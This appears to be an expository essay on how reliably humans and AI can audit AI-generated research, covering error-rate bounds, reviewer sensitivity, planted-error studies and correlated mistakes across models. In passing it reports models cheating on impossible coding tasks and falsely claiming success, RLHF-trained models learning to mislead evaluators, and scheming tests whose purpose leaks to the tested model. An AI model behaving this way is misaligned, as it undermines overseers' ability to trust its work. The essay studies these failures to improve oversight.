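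AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. In one example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who noticed the name could easily fix it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a test's purpose could be revealed by details that a reviewer would never check.

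Shared weights and training data are mainly a problem for replication, because a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake. The volume of AI research overworks reviewers, and it could also spread errors between studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the metrics that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in such a metric would affect every study that relied on it. Finally, more careful reading won't reveal errors in arguments that people can't follow.

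Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from earlier in 2026 as evidence that current systems make serious errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that the systems often misbehave on very hard tasks, but not that the errors are hard to find, since the developers found them. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so the claim that detection will get harder is a prediction.

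### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be misleading at once.

Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone tests it. Each of ten papers describes a different test and correctly states that a dangerous system would have a 20 per cent chance of passing it. A safe system always passes. The system passes all ten tests. If the tests were independent, a dangerous system would do so with a probability of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

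But now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, a dangerous system passes every test. If it is true, a dangerous system passes each test with a probability of one in nine, independently. The figure in each paper is still correct, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The probability that a dangerous system passes all ten is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^10,

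which is almost exactly 10 per cent. The probability that the system is dangerous, given that it passed, is therefore 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or 9.1 per cent.

| Tests passed | Probability of danger, if the tests were independent | Probability of danger, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

After the second paper, more papers of the same kind add almost nothing. A hundred of them would still leave a one-in-eleven chance that the system is dangerous. One extra test that didn't depend on the assumption, with the same 20 per cent pass rate for dangerous systems, would lower that chance to about 2 per cent.

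An auditor who read all ten papers would find no errors, and replicators who made the same assumption would confirm every result, because the mistake lies in how the papers were combined. The combined assessment is also reasoning that people can examine, but there is only one, so nobody can estimate its reliability by sampling.

The obvious remedy is to find out what the papers have in common and allow for it. Some links are easy to see, such as a shared technique. Less obvious ones come from the agents' training, biases that human reviewers share, or assumptions held across the field. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third result is whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Comparing papers only in pairs would miss such a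 link.

Relying on fewer papers simplifies the links, but if an agent picks the most important papers, people have to trust its choice. Debate doesn't yet solve the problem, because a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping these relations as engineers do, with *Bayesian belief networks*, diagrams that show which uncertain claims depend on which others. These networks can represent the shared assumption in the example, but only if someone has thought of it.

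### Average errors and single failures

The harm from a missed error depends on what one failure can do. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* defines a low-stakes setting as one where people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, but care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. An error rate is the right quantity to estimate in such a setting. If at most 1 per cent of 10,000 proofs are wrong and each wrong proof wastes a week of somebody's time, the total loss is at most 100 weeks.

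Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes a result into account. The system should do worse than a fully aligned one by no more than a constant times

ρ × *k* × √*T*.

If *T* grows from 10,000 to a million, the permitted total loss grows tenfold, but the loss per decision falls to a tenth. Early mistakes matter less as the system learns from them. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for simple training problems, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

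The bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. In a high-stakes setting, one decision could cause an irreversible disaster. Suppose a system will make 10,000 such decisions and people want a 99 per cent chance that none of them fails. The failure rate must then be at most about one in a million. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about three million random audits with no failures, 300 times the number of decisions the system will make. Statisticians have other methods for rare failures, but these require assumptions about unseen cases.

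Most mathematics is low-stakes in this sense because later work can usually correct a false theorem before it does much harm, but a decision to release a powerful AI system may not be low-stakes. Christiano also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, their situation may get worse through thousands of small changes, none disastrous by itself.

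Some researchers want to avoid inferring a system's behaviour from samples at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this aim in one researcher's own account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One of his rules is never to assume that a model's average loss, a measure of how badly it does, is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. A sample of 100 will miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs about 99 per cent of the time. If each failure does a million units of harm, the average harm is 100 units per output, but the sample will probably show none.

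ARC's alternative is to estimate a model's behaviour from its internal structure. The post illustrates this by estimating what share of the numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Someone who sampled 300 numbers and found an even number of factors in all of them would estimate a share near 100 per cent. An ARC-style estimate starts from a mathematical argument that the share should be about half and that one number's result gives no information about the others. The 300 results then change the estimate only for those 300 numbers, so the overall estimate stays almost exactly at 50 per cent. If the argument is wrong, the estimate may be badly wrong too, and correcting it requires a better argument.

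ARC is willing to use samples to learn what people ask an AI system, because nobody has optimised the world's questions to mislead the researchers. It is more cautious about sampling the model's behaviour, because training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to fool people. So far ARC has methods that beat sampling for simple networks with random weights, but it admits in the post that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure that training creates. It therefore doesn't yet have a working replacement for sampling trained models.

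### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people usually judge a piece of work by how it was produced as well as by what it contains. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can read it, but can also ask who wrote it and how. Evidence about the process matters more as the evidence from the work itself gets weaker.

The chance that a paper is flawed after passing review depends on both how many flaws the reviewer catches and how often the system produces flawed papers. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all flawed papers and passes every sound one. If 10 per cent of the system's papers are flawed, a paper that passes has a 5.3 per cent chance of being flawed. If good evidence about the system shows that only 1 per cent are flawed, that chance is 0.5 per cent.

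Process evidence about a human colleague is often easy to get, because we may have good reason to believe she is honestly trying to do good research. For AI systems, Carlsmith proposes studying how their behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't, and examining their internal workings. Nobody can score the harder work directly, so he would begin with empirical alignment research, which he thinks people can judge about as well as they judge physics or biology. AI systems could do large amounts of this research to improve the methods for judging more conceptual work. He accepts that a scheming system could distort the evidence.

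In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what tests could show about AI systems before people hand over nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to them. He expects behavioural tests to be useful for improving the systems but doubts that the tests can provide high assurance. He also assumes that other methods have already dealt with scheming and anything else that would make the tests very misleading.

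Greenblatt suggests testing AI systems on comparable work in fields that people understand better, or on unpublished research whose findings the systems can't have memorised. Developers could also deliberately train a system with weak human supervision, then use much better checking to see how it behaves on harder tasks. Repeating this at several levels of supervision would show whether behaviour gets worse as tasks become harder to check. This would indirectly measure the carry-over that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, but applying the results to tasks that nobody can check would still be an extrapolation.

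If AI systems work 50 times as fast as people, a test of a few weeks could cover a project that would take people several years. But for conceptual work, checking the result may take people almost as long as doing it. Other actions, such as building a more capable AI system, are too dangerous to try even once as a test. Greenblatt thinks doing all of this in a few months would probably be "a huge mess". He would still defer to AI systems if the alternatives looked worse, so his case for deferring doesn't depend on tests proving it safe.

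### Which premises can be tested

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The sceptics' case is strong if human auditors miss many serious errors, which researchers can measure by planting errors for them to find. It also depends on how often separate attempts make the same mistake, which researchers can measure using questions with known answers. It is harder to test whether a sample reveals enough about rare failures and future work, though there is evidence on that too. Experiments cannot settle how much risk of disaster to accept, because that is a choice.

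The most worrying tasks have no reference answers, so researchers have to study substitutes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, and finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. They also propose a contest in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team found nearly all of them, the sceptics' case would be weaker for errors of those kinds, but the result would provide little evidence about mistakes the first team hadn't thought of.

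## Do human auditors recognise the errors?

An audit counts the proofs that auditors flag. This count equals the number of wrong proofs only if the auditors make no mistakes, or if the errors they miss happen to balance their false alarms. The sceptics' case depends mainly on how often people pass wrong work, which researchers have measured for journal reviewers, teachers, social scientists and programmers.

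### From flags to errors

Auditors flag some of the wrong proofs, in proportion to their sensitivity, and some of the sound ones, in proportion to one minus their specificity. If a share *p* of the proofs is wrong, then

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Suppose 2 per cent of the proofs are wrong, and the auditors have a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. Their correct flags make up 1 per cent of all proofs and their false alarms 1.96 per cent, so they report an error rate of about 3 per cent. This is about one and a half times the true rate, even though they missed half of the errors, because sound proofs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

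Auditors who know their own sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.0296 − 0.02) / 0.48, or 2 per cent, which is the true error rate. If the auditors assume that their specificity is 97 per cent instead of 98, they expect to flag 3 per cent of an error-free file, so the corrected estimate falls just below zero and they report no errors. If they assume 99 per cent, the estimate is 4 per cent. A mistake about sensitivity matters less here. Assuming 40 per cent instead of 50 gives an estimate of 2.5 per cent, and assuming 60 per cent gives 1.7 per cent.

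Choi and colleagues work out how much uncertainty the correction adds. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and *q* for the observed rate. If the auditors read *n* proofs, and measured their specificity on *s* sound proofs and their sensitivity on *w* wrong ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*s* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*w*] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

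With 300 audits, perfect auditors would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The auditors in the example would have a standard error of 2.0 points even if they knew their sensitivity and specificity exactly, so their 300 audits are about as precise as 47 perfect ones. If they estimated each quantity from 100 proofs, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Auditing more proofs could lower this only to 2.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, which more audits would not improve. Reducing that part to half a point would take about 3,300 proofs already known to be sound.

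### Rechecking the flags

False alarms take less work to correct. In the example, the auditors flag about nine of the 300 proofs, three wrong and six sound. A second specialist can reread these nine, knowing what the alleged error is, and in mathematics she can usually settle whether it is real. If she removes every false alarm, specificity is in effect 100 per cent and the correction reduces to dividing by sensitivity. Three confirmed errors in 300 is a rate of 1 per cent, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2 per cent.

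There is no such shortcut for finding missed errors. The other three wrong proofs are among the 291 that passed, and someone would have to reread all 291 more carefully to find them. An audit of proofs can therefore usually control its false alarms, but its sensitivity has to be measured separately.

### Planted errors

The usual way to measure sensitivity is to insert known mistakes into work that appears to be sound, mix this work unmarked with the rest, and count how many of the mistakes the auditors flag. If they catch 10 of 20, the estimate is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 27 to 73. With sensitivity in that range, an audit that confirmed three errors in 300 would imply a true error rate between 1.4 and 3.7 per cent, before allowing for sampling error in the 300.

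Medical journals have tested whether their reviewers notice errors planted in a paper. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues put eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average, and many mentioned none. Hiding the authors' names and making reviewers sign their reports made no significant difference.

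*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent. Short training packages helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

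These figures may understate reviewers' ability to find errors, since both studies count only what reviewers wrote down, and someone who has found one fatal flaw may stop listing others. An auditor who judges whole papers also needs to find only one error in each. A reviewer who has an independent 29 per cent chance of catching each of nine errors will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. This helps little with proofs, because a wrong proof may contain only one error.

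Planted errors may also be easier to see than natural ones. Whoever plants an error has to think of it and be sure it is wrong, whereas a natural error is one its author has already missed. If auditors catch 80 per cent of planted errors but only 40 per cent of natural ones, a correction based on the first figure will give half the true error rate. Medical reviewers have done poorly on natural faults too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Reporting deficiencies aren't the same kind of fault as the *BMJ*'s planted errors, so the lower figure doesn't show that natural faults are harder to find.

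Reviewers may do better when they know what to look for. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers with an online checklist tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. An auditor with a list of common faults in AI-written proofs might similarly improve, but only at detecting those faults.

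The mix of planted errors also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems combined caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Without the omissions, the combined systems would have scored 100 per cent and the test would not have revealed this blind spot. Litvak did not measure false alarms and says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

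### Experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (July 2026) used planted errors to test people who were checking AI output. They built an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts from Taiwanese universities, all with teaching experience, first rated 12 videos on their own. The experts then saw the AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

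The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the 26 valid planted scores and with 10 per cent of the 80 scores that the researchers considered correct. If these rates held, auditors would flag 10.7 per cent of the units in a file where 2 per cent are wrong, and 10 per cent in a file with no errors. An audit of 300 units could not detect this difference.

Sensitivity also depended on the size of the error. The experts caught 29 per cent of false scores that were two points off, 41 per cent of those three points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. An audit that measures sensitivity on large planted errors and applies it to small ones could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost two.

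Noticing an error rarely led the experts to change their own ratings. They revised 21 per cent of their ratings where the AI's score was false and 17 per cent where it was correct. An audit should therefore ask people whether they think the output is wrong, because most of the errors they notice would not show up as changes to their own work.

Judgements of teaching quality are partly subjective, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so some of the false alarms may be reasonable differences of opinion. The researchers also kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video, and they excluded from the comparison six larger natural disagreements between the AI and the reference answers. The 44 per cent therefore describes errors that the experts could check.

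### Two readers and an adjudicator

In double review, two auditors read the same outputs separately and a third person settles their disagreements. This doesn't require planting errors. Choi and colleagues recommend repeated or adjudicated verdicts when the auditors' reliability is unknown, because a single verdict on each output is then not enough to determine the true accuracy.

The overlap between the two readers' findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 real errors and the second finds 10, with six in common, for a total of 16. The first reader caught six of the second's ten, which suggests a sensitivity of 60 per cent. There should then be about 12 / 0.6 = 20 errors in all, four of which neither reader found. The calculation has the same basis as Hui and Walter's comparison of diagnostic tests and needs the same assumption, that an error one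 reader misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If the file also holds ten errors that neither reader can recognise, both lists stay the same, and the estimate is still 20 although the true number is 30.

Dong and colleagues found a natural error of this kind in a video on cell division, which placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. A panel of these 12 people would have passed the video unanimously, so an adjudicator would have had no disagreement to settle.

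Double reading also halves the number of proofs that auditors can cover, so 300 readings cover only 150 proofs. If each auditor independently catches half of the errors, the pair catches three-quarters, and finding no errors puts an upper bound of 2.6 per cent on the true error rate. With the same result, reading 300 proofs once each at 50 per cent sensitivity would give a bound of 2.0 per cent. The second reading is useful mainly for estimating the sensitivity, so auditors might double-read a random part of the sample and read the rest once.

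### Real errors in published research

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on naturally occurring errors. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science study with its data and code. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Every event included two studies in which the lead authors had already found errors that were not yet public.

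Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave the work to ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. An error counted as major if it could have affected the claims being tested.

| Average per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
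| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

On average, the teams found 15 per cent of the known errors. The study's regression estimates imply a sensitivity of about 22 per cent for the human-only teams, 18 per cent for the AI-assisted teams and 7 per cent for the AI-led teams. The human-only teams found this few even though each team usually had three people, the original code and most of a working day. They also had other tasks to do in that time, so they might have found more if they had spent the day only on errors.

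Teams were assigned at random, so the AI is probably the reason that AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. After adjusting for differences between teams and events, they found about one fewer than human-only teams (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 1.7). One possible reason is that people who delegate reading code stop noticing what the code does. This explanation is uncertain, because AI-assisted participants said in focus groups that they had handed over small tasks and kept control of the concepts. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that the human-only teams may have tried harder.

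The evidence for this effect is not very strong. The human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found far more major errors than any other group, and the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in the share of known errors they missed. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, so the AI-led results provide little evidence about current systems. The choice of model doesn't affect the low sensitivity of the human-only teams or the risk that a helper makes people less attentive.

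AI help had a better result in Dong and colleagues' study. After the experts saw the AI's genuine scores, their average distance from the reference answers fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference answers had read the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' own first ratings. The study also had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

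### Training that makes errors more convincing

Bowkis and colleagues predict that training AI systems for human approval will leave the errors that people are least likely to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already tested a version of this prediction on small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from a second model that imitates human ratings.

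In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For 250 questions, these evaluators judged the model's output from before and after the training, without knowing which version they were reading. Nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers calculated sensitivity only from questions that both versions got wrong.

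| Reward used in training | Wrong answers caught before | Wrong answers caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated judgments on this kind of task | 59% | 35% |
| Imitated general preferences between chatbots | 53% | 30% |

After the training, the evaluators rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. People approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

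The researchers found a similar effect for computer programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. This result is less surprising, because the training rewarded programs based only on the two simplest tests, which the researchers had chosen to resemble the tests people write themselves. More time might have restored some of the lost sensitivity in both tasks.

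A drop in auditors' sensitivity can make a system appear to improve when its error rate has not changed. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong both before and after the training, and sensitivity falls from 59 to 35 per cent, the confirmed error rate drops from 5.9 to 3.5 per cent. Auditors therefore need to measure sensitivity again for each new version.

Wen and colleagues also give evidence that results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary training.

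The newer studies don't show whether this effect has grown. Dong and colleagues tested a 2026 system but did not compare versions before and after training. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that a persuasive model need not leave its readers worse off if another model argues against it.

### What a clean audit can claim

If 300 random audits raise no flags, or only flags that a recheck refutes, the usual upper bound of 0.99 per cent applies to *p* multiplied by the sensitivity. Auditors must therefore divide it by the sensitivity to bound *p* itself.

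| Sensitivity | Where it comes from | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumed in the standard formula | 0.99% |
| 44% | Experts and planted AI scores (Dong and colleagues) | 2.3% |
| 35% | Readers of answers after training (Wen and colleagues) | 2.8% |
| 29% | Medical reviewers, first paper (Schroter and colleagues) | 3.4% |
| 22% | Human-only teams (Brodeur and colleagues) | 4.5% |

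These bounds treat the sensitivity as exact. If the auditors estimated it by catching 10 of 20 planted errors, they should divide by the lower end of its confidence interval and allow for uncertainty in both the sensitivity and the rate of errors found. The 95 per cent upper bound is then 4.5 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent if the sensitivity were known to be 50 per cent. This calculation also assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

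None of the sensitivities in the table comes from mathematicians reading proofs. A specialist with several days for one proof may do much better than a reviewer with an evening for a medical paper. But Browning's team overlooked mistakes in theorem statements that were far shorter than a proof. Auditors of AI-written mathematics would have to measure their own sensitivity by planting errors in the kind of proofs they audit and allowing the same reading time as in the actual audit.

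On its own, a clean sample of 300 shows only that, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of the proofs contain an error that these auditors would recognise in the time they had. It sets no limit on other errors. The audit would have given the same result even if a fifth of the proofs contained a mistake that nobody on the team could see.

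## Do independent attempts make the same mistakes?

Blind replication can't expose a mistake that the replicator also makes. Keeping the two parties apart prevents copying, but both can still reach the same tempting wrong answer.

### What shared mistakes do to agreement

In the earlier example, each party errs on 10 per cent of questions, and each question has five possible wrong answers. If the errors are independent, about 0.25 per cent of the agreed answers are wrong. Now suppose both parties err on 5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent, and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases instead of 20 per cent.

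| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.8% | 2% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.2% | 3% |
| **Share of agreed answers that are wrong** | **0.25%** | **3.4%** |

The last row is 3 / (85 + 3), or about 3.4 per cent, almost fourteen times the figure under independence. The two parties also disagree less often, on 12 per cent of questions instead of 18.8 per cent, so the results look more reassuring although neither party has become more accurate.

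Reconciling disagreements doesn't reveal the errors that both systems share. The two systems disagree about 250 of the 10,000 theorems. If they are equally good, the original is wrong in about 125 of those cases, however much the errors overlap. The agreements contain only one or two more wrong verdicts if the errors are independent, but another 125 if half of each system's errors are shared, and another 1,125 if nine-tenths are. The experts would find the same thing in the 250 disagreements in all three cases.

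### Why blind attempts fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority result. The method was expensive, so engineers used it mostly for safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again.

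Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that separate teams can fail together without any contact. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. θ is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with a probability equal to the mean of θ. Two separately written programs both fail on a given input with probability θ², so over all inputs they fail together with a probability equal to the mean of θ²:

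mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would give only the first term on the right. A variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent that independence would give.

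Difficulty alone can produce the 5 per cent of joint errors in the example above. If every attempt is right on the same four-fifths of the questions and has an even chance of being wrong on each of the rest, the mean of θ is 0.1 and the mean of θ² is 0.05.

A third attempt then helps much less than expected. Suppose one tempting wrong answer accounts for just over three-quarters of the mistakes on each hard question, which produces the 60 per cent match. If a third blind attempt also agrees, the share of wrong answers falls from 3.4 to 1.3 per cent. If errors were independent, it would fall from 0.25 to below 0.01 per cent.

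Low error rates don't remove the effect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

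If most programmers' versions of a program fail on certain inputs, a majority vote makes the results on those inputs worse, just as enlarging a panel does when most readers share a mistaken view. Adding more versions then can't reduce the system's failure rate below a fixed level.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment. The researchers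 then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when only two joint failures were expected.

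Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point can be 180 degrees. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so different schooling didn't prevent them. The most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

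The result started a long dispute. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson answered their critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics had called the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and said that their own more disciplined experiment had found few identical faults.

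Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that the critics had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also reported that a group led by Eckhardt at NASA, using 20 programs from four universities, had reached the same conclusion. That replication is a better answer to the objection about casual methods than the argument over programming standards is, because the NASA group used a development method very similar to the critics' own.

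Redundancy can still be useful, and neither experiment shows otherwise. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004 per cent, an improvement of more than seventeen times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001 per cent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. Their experiment is evidence that blind replication of AI reasoning can help a great deal and still reduce errors far less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

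### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60 per cent in the agreement example comes from the Helm figure. That figure gives only the last part of the calculation, which also requires measuring how often both models are wrong.

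Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A developer who replaces two weak replicators with two strong ones will therefore get fewer errors, but when both replicators are wrong, they may be more likely to give the same wrong answer.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If the answer key is wrong, researchers will count two models that both give the right answer as sharing an error. The same caution applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), in which all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On seven of those, at least 36 models picked the same wrong option out of nine. Someone would have to recheck these questions before treating them as blind spots.

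*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For comparison, if 15 independent models were each right 75 per cent of the time, a majority vote would be right on about 98 per cent of two-option questions.

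At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. This is weak evidence that the group had the knowledge but failed to combine it, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer almost 99 per cent of the time. The best model was more accurate than the vote, but people need reference answers to find out which model is best.

### A measure of similarity, and its effect on judges

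Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure that corrects for this, called *error consistency*:

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The observed overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is the share that independent models of the same accuracy would produce. In the shared-error example these are 90 and 82 per cent, so error consistency is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, compared with zero for independent models.

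Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, whereas Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model gives to each option. With only the final answers, the observed agreement in the example is 88 per cent and the expected agreement is 81.2 per cent, so CAPA is 0.36.

The researchers then had nine AI judges, without access to the reference answers, mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67 per cent for a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

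Kim and colleagues scored models by how often their answers matched a judge model's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a mistake shared with the judge counted as correct. Using a judge from another company reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Claims that more checkers make failures vanish

Some systems promise failure rates that fall exponentially as their designers add checkers. In the check-and-regenerate system by Watts and Sokol, one model proposes an answer and *n* copies of a checker vote on it. If fewer than *k* approve, the first model tries again. An answer that each checker approves with probability *a* passes with probability

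Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) × *a*^*i* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*).

The formula assumes that the votes on one answer are independent, like separate tosses of the same coin. That is reasonable for copies of one model that differ only through random sampling. But *a* depends on what the model can and can't detect, and more votes only make the estimate of *a* more precise.

The proof of an exponential decline also assumes that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. Raising *n* and *k* together gradually filters out every answer except that one, even if it is wrong.

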